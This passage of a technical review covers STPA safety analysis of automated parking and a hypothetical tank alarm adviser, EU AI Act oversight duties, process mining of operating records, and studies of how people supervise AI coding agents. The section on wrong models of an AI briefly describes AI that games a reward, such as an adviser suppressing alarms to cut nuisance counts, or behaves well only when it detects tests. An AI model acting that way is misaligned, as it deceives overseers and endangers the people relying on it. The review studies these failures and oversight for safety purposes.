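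*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation by General Motors and MIT, uses the example of a driver who does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle during automated parking. The analyst works backwards from this unsafe action to what the driver might believe.

The driver may be wrong about the state of the process, thinking that the parking system is on when it has switched itself off. A driver who knows that the system is on may be wrong about its behaviour, expecting it to brake when it will not. A driver who has seen the obstacle may be wrong about the environment, not realising that the car will hit it.

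Next, the analyst asks how the driver came to hold the belief. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change, or may have noticed it without understanding what it meant. The two cases need different remedies, because a louder signal might help a driver who missed the change but not one who misunderstood it.

Drivers can also understand the situation correctly and still not brake. They may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is parking the car. They may try to switch the system off first, or still be waiting for it to act. Better information about the situation, such as a clearer picture of the obstacle, would not help in any of these cases.

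Green and colleagues also distinguish between a driver who believes that there is no pedestrian and one who knows that they don't know whether there is one. The second driver may stop and check. Likewise, if a level sensor fails, a display that shows "level unknown" is safer than one that keeps showing the last good value, because it gives the operator a reason to look at the gauge.

They then counted the unsafe control actions in four designs of the parking system.

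| Design | What the computer does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| Level 2a | Also brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Also shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The driver's total hardly falls as the computer takes over more work, and it is highest in the most automated design. This fits Bainbridge's argument that automation changes the operator's job without removing it. But the analysis counts each way to go wrong once, whether it happens every day or once a year, so the totals don't show that the Level 3 car is the most dangerous.

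Levels 2a and 2b have only 30 of the driver's unsafe actions in common, although the industry classes both designs as partial automation. A company that upgraded from one to the other could not assume its earlier analysis of the driver still applied.

France's MIT thesis, *Engineering for humans*, uses the extension to compare four versions of automated parking. One of its aims is to give human factors specialists and other engineers a common framework for discussion. Designers can make such a comparison before they have a prototype or a detailed simulation, so the drivers in the analysis are hypothetical. Somebody still has to find out which of these beliefs real drivers hold.

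France and Thomas demonstrate the extension on pitch control during stall recovery, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Suppose the unsafe action is not lowering the nose, which a pilot normally has to do to recover from a stall. The pilot may not believe that the aircraft has stalled, or may recognise the stall but be wrong about how the aircraft will respond. A clearer warning might remedy the first problem, and different training the second. Since the accident had already happened, the exercise can show that the model organises an explanation well, but not that an analyst would have predicted the accident.

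### Three wrong models and one tank

The most important unsafe control action for the tank is the operator not closing the inlet valve by minute 18 while a fault is filling the tank. At least three models could be wrong when this happens, and the design change to consider depends on which model is wrong.

**The operator's model of the tank.** The handover note lists a planned fill, but somebody has cancelled it, and the level is rising because of the fault. The alarm sounds at minute 4, as it does early in every fill unless an operator has raised the limit. The operator assumes it is the usual nuisance alarm and plans to end the fill at minute 20. By the time the valve shuts, at minute 22, the tank has been overflowing for two minutes. The operator received correct feedback but misinterpreted it because they wrongly believed that a fill was under way. More alarms of the same kind would not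 help much, but the tank display could show whether anybody has started a fill.

**The operator's model of the adviser.** The adviser used to hold alarms for at most 3 minutes. Since an update, it can hold them for up to 10 minutes when many sound at once, but nobody has told the operator. The operator sees no tank alarm on the list and assumes the level is normal. The alarm appears at minute 14 and the operator responds in 6 minutes, which is quick for this control room but two minutes too late. With the old limit, the same response would have produced a command at minute 13. An operator who knew about the change might have checked the separate gauge. The display should list the alarms the adviser is holding and how long it has held them, and the designers should set a limit that an update can't change without a new analysis.

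**The adviser's model of the operator.** The adviser treats an open tank display as a sign that the operator is watching the level, so it shows the alarm once, moves it down the list and doesn't repeat it. But the operator opened that display at the start of the shift and is now working at another screen. The designers could try to improve the adviser's estimate of attention, perhaps with a camera, but it would be simpler to require the adviser to keep the alarm at the top of the list until the level stops rising. The adviser could then handle this alarm safely without estimating the operator's attention.

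In practice, an analyst would write many more scenarios than these, including some in which every model is right. Suppose the operator gives the command at minute 17, before the deadline of minute 18, but the valve is worn and takes 4 minutes to close. The tank overflows at minute 20 and the valve shuts at minute 21. Nobody has committed an unsafe control action as the analysis defined it, but the deadline was based on the valve closing faster.

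For Leveson and Thomas, a scenario in which a controller lacked information is unfinished until the analyst explains why. "The operator did not notice the alarm" would be unfinished, for example. This requirement is one of the best features of the method, because explaining the missed alarm will usually lead the analyst to something a designer can change.

### Wrong models of an AI

The adviser in these scenarios follows fairly simple rules. An operator could be wrong in more ways about an adviser that has learned from data. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues listed six such mistakes, including misjudging the AI's abilities, failing to notice drift, and three mistakes about the AI's goals.

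The AI may have learned exactly what its training rewarded, but the reward did not quite match what the designers wanted. It may have learned a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in tests. Or it may behave well during tests because it can detect them, then pursue a different goal afterwards.

A badly chosen reward could easily affect an alarm adviser. Suppose a company wants fewer nuisance alarms, so it trains an adviser to reduce the number of alarms that operators acknowledge without doing anything. Operators often wait before they act on the tank's early alarm, so the adviser could learn to hold that alarm back. Tests that counted nuisance alarms would show an improvement, and the operators would have a quieter control room and perhaps trust the adviser more.

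Deliberate concealment is much less plausible in software that only ranks alarms than in a general-purpose agent. Barrett and colleagues also restrict their detailed analysis to a human who controls a system containing AI. They leave out AI that assists a human controller, as the adviser does. Their list is therefore a useful source of questions about the tank, but they did not develop it for this arrangement.

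European law will require designers to help people form an accurate model of some AI systems. Under the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

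STPA can turn these duties into specific requirements. An operator can override the adviser's decision to hold an alarm only if they know it is holding one, so the power to override depends on feedback that the tank's control structure lacked. Awareness of over-reliance is a weaker protection, because an operator may know that people trust such software too much and still have no time to check the gauge.

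These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

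The tank adviser might not be covered at all. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component, which depends on what the provider intends it to do. According to the amending regulation, software meant solely to assist users does not fulfil a safety function. If a provider described an alarm adviser that way, its classification would rest on the provider's idea of the work, even if operators came to depend on it to prevent an overflow.

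### The organisation around the control room

A control structure can also include departments and managers. Idaho National Laboratory has used STPA in this way for *information automation*, which gives people at a nuclear plant the information they need for a particular job, based on continuous measurements of the plant's performance. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) analyses a generic system for preventive maintenance. It maps how the system's departments control, inform and communicate with each other, then looks for control actions that would be ineffective.

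The analysis produced six constraints on the whole system and 27 design requirements. Some gaps were visible in the diagram before the detailed work began. Important parts of the organisation at the same level had no communication link between them. An ordinary organisation chart would probably not reveal this, because it mainly shows who reports to whom.

Joe and colleagues also examined a real incident, in which somebody unintentionally started an emergency diesel generator at a partner company's plant. They used CAST, a related method that works backwards from an event. They found that perceived time and schedule pressure had exposed weak coordination within and between departments. An accurate warning from monitoring software may therefore achieve little if it reaches one department and the people about to do the work are in another.

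The evaluation was still in progress, and Joe and colleagues expected to change the requirements as they refined the analysis. The results so far are good evidence that STPA can find gaps in a maintenance organisation. They do not show whether a plant that met all 27 requirements would have fewer incidents, since the information system was still a preliminary model. Because the maintenance system was generic, it also had no staff who could point out where the diagram differed from their work.

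### Bringing operators into the analysis

An STPA analysis is a form of work as imagined, because its control structure, unsafe actions and scenarios all describe what an analyst thinks could happen. It is more careful than most such forms, since the analyst looks for what could go wrong and does not assume that people will follow the procedure. But the tank scenarios depended on knowing that the early alarm sounds during planned fills and that operators leave displays open all shift. An analyst with only the design documents might have written that the operator was tired or badly trained.

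The 2025 version of CRIOP, a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms, pairs design checklists with scenario sessions that operators attend. For the tank, one checklist item could be whether the operator can see which alarms the adviser is holding. A checklist is a quick way to catch a known kind of fault, but somebody has to have thought of the question beforehand.

A scenario session can bring up things not on the list. The group might go through the overflow minute by minute, and at minute 4 an operator could explain that nobody reacts to that alarm during a fill. The designers could then ask how operators tell a fill from a fault, and whether their method still works at night or just after a handover. Holding such a session before finishing the third step of an STPA would be sensible, because the table of unsafe actions should include what operators know about unusual circumstances.

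Operators' accounts in these sessions are still work as disclosed, and operators can be wrong about how they would use an adviser they have never seen. Analysts therefore still need to do some observation in the existing control room, and more after the new system arrives.

### Auditing the assumptions

An analysis that was right at the start can become wrong, which is why its assumptions need auditing while the system is in use. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, a collision-warning system that can advise pilots to climb or descend. Its designers let pilots turn off this advice so that it would not distract them at critical moments, but a pilot could then leave it off for too long. The design therefore assumed that pilots would turn it off only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways. Leveson and Thomas suggest that airlines could use recorded flight data to check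 automatically for violations of assumptions like this one.

The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen without such checks. The designers of TCAS had assumed that pilots would follow its instructions over an air traffic controller's if the two conflicted, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not given that training for a long time. The Swiss control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but had for some time been breaking that rule at night. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert, and the controller did not know.

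Any of these facts could have served as a warning before the accident. According to Leveson and Thomas, apparently either nobody was responsible for making sure the airline's training took place, or the people responsible were not doing so. Nobody had checked whether pilots had previously disregarded TCAS in a conflict. An assumption about how pilots would respond was also important in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

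For the tank, the designers could give the plant a short list of assumptions, with a check and a limit for each.

| Assumption | Check | Review the design if |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of responses take no more than 14 minutes | Measure responses to real alarms and in simulator trials | The 95th percentile exceeds 14 minutes |
| The valve closes in 2 minutes | Time it during maintenance | It takes longer |
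| The adviser holds no high-level alarm beyond its agreed limit | Compare when the alarm began with when it appeared | Any hold is longer |
| Operators can tell a planned fill from a fault | Watch several fills and ask the operators what they are relying on | They rely only on the handover note |
| Operators know what the adviser can hold back | Ask operators on each shift after every update | Their answers differ from the software's settings |

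Each check needs a named person to carry it out and somebody with the authority to change the design afterwards. An auditor who asks whether operators follow the alarm procedure will probably be told that they do, as the laser supervisor was in the operating theatre. The auditor would probably learn more by asking an operator to explain the last three tank alarms.

Managers may be tempted to drop the checks after a few years without an accident. Barrett and colleagues describe how people can lose control of an AI system this way, by treating the absence of accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary. With one dangerous fault a year and a 5% chance each time that the operator responds too late, the tank has about a 77% chance of going five years without an overflow. Five years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the assumptions still hold, so the plant has to check response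 times and alarm delays directly.

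## Operating records and conformance checking

Control systems, patient monitors and software tools already record much of what happens on a shift, so a plant can often measure response times without an observer. Control-room computers store alarms and commands, aircraft store flight data, and programming tools store each user request. *Process mining* is a family of techniques for building models of work from such records. The records cover nights, weekends and the rare faults that an observer would probably miss, but they leave out most of what operators do away from the computer.

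### Building an event log

Process mining starts from an *event log*, a table with one event per row. Its columns must include the case the event belongs to, the activity and the time. In the radiotherapy department that Bakhtiari (2025) describes in *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, each case is a patient and the activities include importing a scan and checking a treatment plan. For the tank, each case could be one high-level alarm.

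| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm 31 | Alarm | 02:04:00 |
| Alarm 31 | Check level | 02:04:40 |
| Alarm 31 | Close valve | 02:05:10 |
| Alarm 31 | Acknowledge | 02:05:30 |

Control systems usually keep one long stream of messages instead, in which the tank's events are mixed with those from the rest of the plant. Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues (2022) developed a way to turn such a stream into a log that gives the start and end of each alarm and the operator actions it triggered. They tried it on data from a hydrofluoric acid alkylation plant and concluded that process mining of alarms needs a log designed for the purpose. An analyst still has to decide whether an alarm triggered an action, because the computer records only that an operator closed a valve, for example, after the alarm.

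The analyst also has to choose what counts as a case. The tank operators raise the alarm limit before each planned fill, so the model leaves out this habit if each case begins with the alarm. Treating a whole fill as one case includes the change as the first step.

Some activities leave only an indirect sign in the log. The log records "Check level" when somebody opens the tank display, so operators who leave the display open all shift can check the level without creating a new entry.

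### Discovering the process

In *process discovery*, software builds a model of the work from the log, without using the written procedure. Suppose the log contains 100 tank alarms with these sequences.

| Recorded sequence | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Alarm, acknowledge, check level, close valve, write log | 55 |
| Alarm, check level, close valve, acknowledge | 30 |
| Alarm, acknowledge | 15 |

The simplest methods count how often one activity directly follows another. After the alarm, the operator first acknowledges it in 70 cases and first checks the level in 30, so the diagram shows two routes to the valve instead of the one a designer would expect from the procedure alone.

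The diagram can also allow sequences that never happened. Operators sometimes acknowledge after closing the valve, and sometimes check the level after acknowledging. Joining these links creates a loop in which an operator could check, close and acknowledge repeatedly. More elaborate methods try to avoid such false sequences and ignore rare or faulty records, but a method that drops rare sequences may also drop the one that matters for safety.

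Bakhtiari lists four ways to judge a discovered model. *Fitness* is the share of recorded behaviour that the model can reproduce, and *precision* is how well it excludes behaviour that nobody recorded. The other two are how well it handles new cases and whether it is simple enough to read. These aims conflict. For example, a diagram that allowed every step to follow every other would have perfect fitness but be useless to a designer.

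### Alignment and fitness

*Conformance checking* measures how far recorded sequences of actions depart from a model of the procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) names three main groups of techniques. Rule-based techniques test separate conditions. One rule in *A process mining approach for clinical guidelines compliance* tests whether a rectal-cancer patient's radiotherapy dose was between 45 and 54 gray. Token-based replay runs each record through the model and counts the points where the two don't match. Alignment looks for the closest match between the record and the model.

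An alignment compares the procedure and the record step by step. In *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), an event in the record that the model cannot reproduce is a *log move*, and a step in the model with no matching event is a *model move*. Each usually carries a penalty of one point, and a match carries none. The tank's procedure is alarm, acknowledge, check level, close valve, write log. Alarm 31 aligns with it as follows.

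| Procedure | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Match |
| Acknowledge | (none) | Model move |
| Check level | Check level | Match |
| Close valve | Close valve | Match |
| (none) | Acknowledge | Log move |
| Write log | (none) | Model move |

This is the best alignment, with three mismatches. The analyst could match the two acknowledgements instead, but then checking the level and closing the valve would be unmatched on both sides, for a total of five. In the worst possible alignment nothing matches, so all five steps of the procedure and all four events in the record count as mismatches, which makes nine. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) gives the usual formula:

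fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst)

For alarm 31, this is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. The fitness of a whole log is the average fitness of its cases, which is about 0.84 for the 100 alarms.

The operator lost two of the three points for a single late acknowledgement, which counts once as missing and once as extra. Leaving the acknowledgement until last let the operator act sooner on the tank. Work with a low score can therefore be safe, and even better than work with a high score.

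| Record | Fitness | What happens to the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, check level, close valve, acknowledge | 0.67 | The valve closes early |
| Alarm, acknowledge, check level, write log | 0.89 | Nobody closes the valve |
| All five steps in order, with the valve command at minute 25 | 1.00 | It has already overflowed |

Analysts can give mismatches different penalties. If the penalty for failing to close the valve is ten points and the penalty for every other mismatch is still one, the first record scores 0.83 and the second falls to 0.44. This ranks the records better, but it depends on the analyst's opinion about which step matters. The third record would still score 1.00 because the calculation uses only the order of steps, so the plant would need a separate rule about time.

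### A year of radiotherapy planning

Bakhtiari compared a year of records from one radiotherapy department with its planned eight-activity process. The paper reports 538 cases in one place and 617 in another. Fitness was 0.95 by token replay and 0.91 by alignment. Most cases matched the plan completely, but a few scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Because of these low scores, the department looked at two slow steps, the outlining of healthy organs on the scan and the physicist's check.

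The most interesting finding came from discussing the log rather than from the fitness score. The log showed that the therapists' final check of each plan took a long time, which looked like inefficiency. At a morning meeting, the therapists explained that they had deliberately left the check until the day before treatment began. They agreed to do it sooner when their workload allowed, which would leave more time to correct any problem.

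The department had also introduced AI software to outline organs. Early analysis found no significant reduction in task time, but the staff who used the software said their work had become much more comfortable. A manager who saw only the timestamps might have concluded that the software made no difference.

A mismatch also does not show whether the work or the model is at fault. The hospital staff who drew the process model in *Analysis the patients' careflows using process mining* saw it as an ideal for planning and expected it to be far from the actual process in many cases. Scoring people against such a model would mostly measure how unrealistic it was. After a low score, it is more useful to look for departures that many people share and then ask those people why they make them.

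### Alarm logs in intensive care

Alarm logs are simpler than full event logs because they record mainly what the equipment did. In *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, Poncette, Wunderlich and colleagues (2021) analysed 93 days of 2019 data from a 21-bed surgical unit in Berlin. The monitors produced an average of 152.5 alarms per bed per day. If all beds were in use, that is about 3,200 a day for the unit, or one every 27 seconds. About 70 times a day, a single bed had ten or more alarms within ten minutes.

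These figures describe the load on staff well but show little about how staff dealt with it. The log did not record whether an alarm was true or whether anybody treated the patient afterwards. Poncette and colleagues did measure how often staff used the pause button properly. The button silences all alarms for up to three minutes, for example while nurses turn a patient, and staff are supposed to switch the alarms back on before leaving. The measure therefore counts a pause as proper if somebody ended it early. Even a nurse who stayed at the bedside for the full three minutes would be counted as misusing the button.

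*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) compared four units at the same hospital over 113 days during the pandemic. The two temporary COVID-19 units had about 151 alarms per bed per day and the two ordinary ones about 122. One of the ordinary units, a 21-bed surgical unit that was apparently the one in the earlier study, had about 123. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 152.5, because the researchers left out ventilator alarms after transmission errors spoiled the data. Ventilators had been the largest source of alarms in 2019.

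The logs also did not include alarms from dialysis machines and infusion pumps. Staff described the dialysis alarms as very loud and unpleasant, and said that many COVID-19 patients had seven or more pumps. So the real difference between the units was probably larger than the difference in the logs.

Nurses in the COVID-19 units needed about 30 seconds to put on protective equipment before they could enter a room and silence an alarm. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore expected alarms there to last longer, but the median duration was similar in both kinds of unit. This may be because many alarms stop by themselves when the reading returns to normal. The data did not include the reason each alarm ended, so the researchers could not calculate response times.

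Brief alarms are common elsewhere too. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Staff may have dealt with some of these brief alarms, but they probably did not reach the baby before most of them stopped.

Alarms that clear by themselves can distort an estimate of response time. Suppose a tank alarm clears after 5 minutes. The log will include a response from an operator who takes 3 minutes, but not from one who would have taken 12, because the alarm has already cleared. If the analyst discards alarms without a response, the slowest responses are lost and the estimated 95th percentile is too low. The analyst should keep those cases and record the response time as "more than 5 minutes", which standard methods for survival data can handle.

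The evidence for new AI warning systems has a similar gap. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) estimates the number of alarms by counting an eight-hour block as one alarm if the risk score reaches the threshold at any point. The underlying data do not record whether a hospital mutes repeated alerts. The estimate is fair for comparing two algorithms, but nurses might hear many more alarms than it suggests.

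### How people supervise AI agents

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, leave much fuller records of supervision. Many ask permission before they act, so the log contains both the request and the user's answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent, approved 97% of these requests.

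A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before it started work, which is better evidence of how carefully they review, although people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. The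 decline during a session is still worrying, because real users also face long runs of harmless requests.

Developers' own accounts agree with this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This is work as disclosed, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the result gives little support to the idea that warnings alone would make people read what they approve.

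Approval requests often give the user little to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script will do. Some users turned the requests off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. The tank operators' early alarm has the same weakness, since it goes off during every planned fill.

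People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

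That is plausible, but somebody who no longer approves each action can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the increase would occur even if people watched less closely. The common reasons for interrupting also varied. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations themselves.

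Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A company that counted only interruptions would miss most of this supervision. Correcting the agent afterwards can fix a badly written function, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

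The two studies differ on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, particularly on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The programmers who publish their sessions may be unusual, and the two teams may have classified the stops differently.

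*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows a longer trend in reviews of finished code. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

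Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers approved more by habit and inspected less. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The log records comments and decisions, but not whether reviewers read the code. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to measure how many faults got through review.

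The record may even be wrong about who acted. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) analysed the log of one very long session in which an agent turned a mathematics textbook into computer-checked proofs. Of the 764 messages attributed to the user, a program had sent 635 automatically and a person had sent 129, of which 59 were corrections. An analyst who trusted the log's attribution would have greatly overestimated how closely the person supervised the agent.

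Changes to the software can also make earlier and later measurements hard to compare. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, so most routine requests no longer reach the user. If the approval rate then falls, it could simply be because the remaining requests are the doubtful ones.

### Faults in the record

*A novel trace-based sampling method for conformance checking* lists several reasons why a log can differ from a process model. The log may reflect something that happened in the work itself, such as an interruption, or it may contain recording errors, such as wrongly entered activities, missing or duplicated values, and times taken from unsynchronized clocks.

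A small clock error can change a fitness score. Suppose the alarm server and the valve controller keep separate logs, and the alarm server's clock is 25 seconds fast. The operator acknowledges an alarm after 30 seconds, opens the tank display after 35 and closes the valve after 50, but forgets to write the log entry. The true sequence has one mismatch and a fitness of 0.89. In the combined log, the alarm appears at 25 seconds and the acknowledgement at 55, after the valve command. This is the same sequence as for alarm 31, and its fitness is 0.67. It is therefore worth checking the clocks before drawing any conclusion about people from the score.

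Work that leaves no record is harder to correct for. An alarm log would not include the field operator in Brazil who noticed a leaking tank and phoned the control room, or the care with which the Duke nurses chose their words to doctors. But an analyst can combine the log with observation. For the tank, an observer might learn why operators raise the alarm limit, and a year of logs could show how often they forgot to lower it.

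### Recording operators

There is a good case for keeping these records. They do not depend on memory or on what people are willing to admit, and they can reveal a slow change that no single shift would notice. They can also protect operators. If the AI adviser held an alarm back for ten minutes, the operator can use the log to prove that they could not have responded in time.

But the same log can be used against the operator. A supervisor who sees a fitness of 0.67 may reprimand the person who closed the valve first. Operators who know that the plant scores them can easily raise their score by acknowledging alarms at once and always writing the log, whether or not this helps them control the tank. The records would then match the procedure more closely, but the work would be slower, and the analyst would lose the evidence that operators had found a quicker order. Staff might also stop using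 the control system for actions they would rather not explain, such as moving an alarm limit, and find unrecorded workarounds.

Young (2026) similarly argues in *Adoption Telemetry* that scoring individual employees on their AI use would turn measurement into surveillance and weaken the trust that honest data depend on. Young therefore proposes reporting results only for groups above a minimum size. The paper argues for this design but does not study how employees react to it.

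Reporting by group is harder in a control room, where a night shift may have two or three people. Deleting their names does little to protect them if a manager can compare the times with the rota. Poncette and colleagues shifted the dates in the intensive-care log by a random amount and replaced the bed numbers with codes, but preserved the time of day, the weekends and the season. This protects people better than deleting names alone and still allows most of the statistics, but nobody can match the published log with a particular incident or repair.

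Relying on consent also has drawbacks. Baumann and colleagues used only sessions that programmers had chosen to publish, which is fair to the programmers but makes the sample less representative. An employee's consent also means less than a volunteer's, because refusing may harm the employee's position at work. It would be more meaningful for the plant and its operators, or their union, to agree before recording starts on what the data are for, who can see them, how long the plant keeps them and whether managers may use them for discipline.

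Staff are also needed to interpret the results. In the radiotherapy department's incident system, staff are asked who noticed a problem or was affected by it, but deliberately not who caused it. Poncette and colleagues recommend showing alarm statistics to the nurses and doctors on the unit and setting goals with them. People are more likely to explain a strange pattern, as the therapists did with their late checks, if the explanation will not be held against them.

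Many safety questions can be answered with much less data than a plant could collect. To test whether 95% of responses to the tank alarm take no more than 14 minutes, the plant needs the times of the alarm and the valve command, and the cases in which no command came, but not the operator's name. An adviser that repeats an alarm when the operator seems busy elsewhere needs some sign of what that person is doing at the time, but it can discard the information once the alarm is over.

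## Simulator experiments and computational models of operators

Operating records rarely contain enough dangerous faults to compare two alarm designs, and plant staff can't cause them on purpose. In a simulator, researchers can give many people the same fault, change one part of the interface and measure the difference. They can also use the results to build *computational models*, which are programs or equations that predict an operator's actions, timing or errors.

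### Four groups in a simulated chemical plant

In one such experiment, 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were university staff. Each had an hour of training and an hour of test scenarios. Two papers draw on this experiment, so they count as one body of evidence. The observers' notes are in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, and the statistics are in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), *Managing the unexpected*.

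The researchers compared three ways of presenting procedures, with 23 people in each of four groups.

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen, with an AI adviser |

The adviser detected faults early, described their likely consequences and suggested a short list of steps. Every participant faced three faults. In the first, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until minute 18, when, in the scenario, a field operator would have repaired the cooling.

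The researchers analysed the results of 87 people. In the first two scenarios, the group with the adviser reacted and recovered faster than the group with only on-screen procedures. Some of the extra speed probably came from the early notice rather than the advice, since times were measured from the start of the fault. The second fault also had milder consequences in the adviser group, but the error rate did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Prioritising the alarms reduced errors in the flood, but not in the easier scenarios.

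The observers saw many people in the fourth group ignore the adviser and use the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some turned to it only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the adviser. During the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but nobody did. One person pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue.

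Amazu and colleagues recommend showing the adviser's suggestions only on request, so that operators use their own judgement first. This would reduce the apparent conflicts, but operators could also lose the early notice. It might be better to announce the fault at once and let the operator choose when to open the suggested steps.

### Predicting errors from behaviour

In the 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues also tested whether simulator logs can predict which runs will end in failure. They fitted two models, with inputs that include the number of alarms, how many the participant acknowledged, how many plant displays they opened, their reaction and response times, the scenario and the group.

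One was logistic regression, which gives each input x a weight β and converts the total into a probability:

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …))

The other was a Bayesian network, which estimates how common each value of an input is among failed and successful runs, and allows each input to depend on one other. The network classified 89.5% of the test runs correctly and found 78% of the failures. Logistic regression classified 86% correctly and found 71% of the failures. A program that always predicted success would have been right for about 72% of the test runs.

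These good scores don't show that the models could warn anyone in time. The most informative input for the network was the number of alarms over the whole scenario, which is known only at the end. A participant who is losing control of the reactor also sets off more alarms, so the network is partly detecting a failure that has already begun. The next most informative input was which of the three faults had occurred, but software in a real plant would have to diagnose the fault itself. The time to the first action had no predictive value. A fairer test would use only the first few minutes of each run.

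The two models also disagree about which set-up was best in the alarm flood. These are their estimates of the chance of success.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The network ranks prioritised alarms with paper procedures highest, and the regression ranks the AI adviser highest. The regression has a single weight for the group number, so the effect of the group can only rise or fall steadily from 1 to 4, and a set-up in the middle can't come out best. The network's ranking is also uncertain, because the differences in error rate between groups 2 and 3 and between groups 3 and 4 were not statistically significant.

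### More automation, and what happens when it fails

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) examined how much an automated procedure should do without the operator's approval. The same participants carried out a simulated emergency procedure under both *management by consent*, in which the automation acts only after the operator approves, and *management by exception*, in which it acts unless the operator objects.

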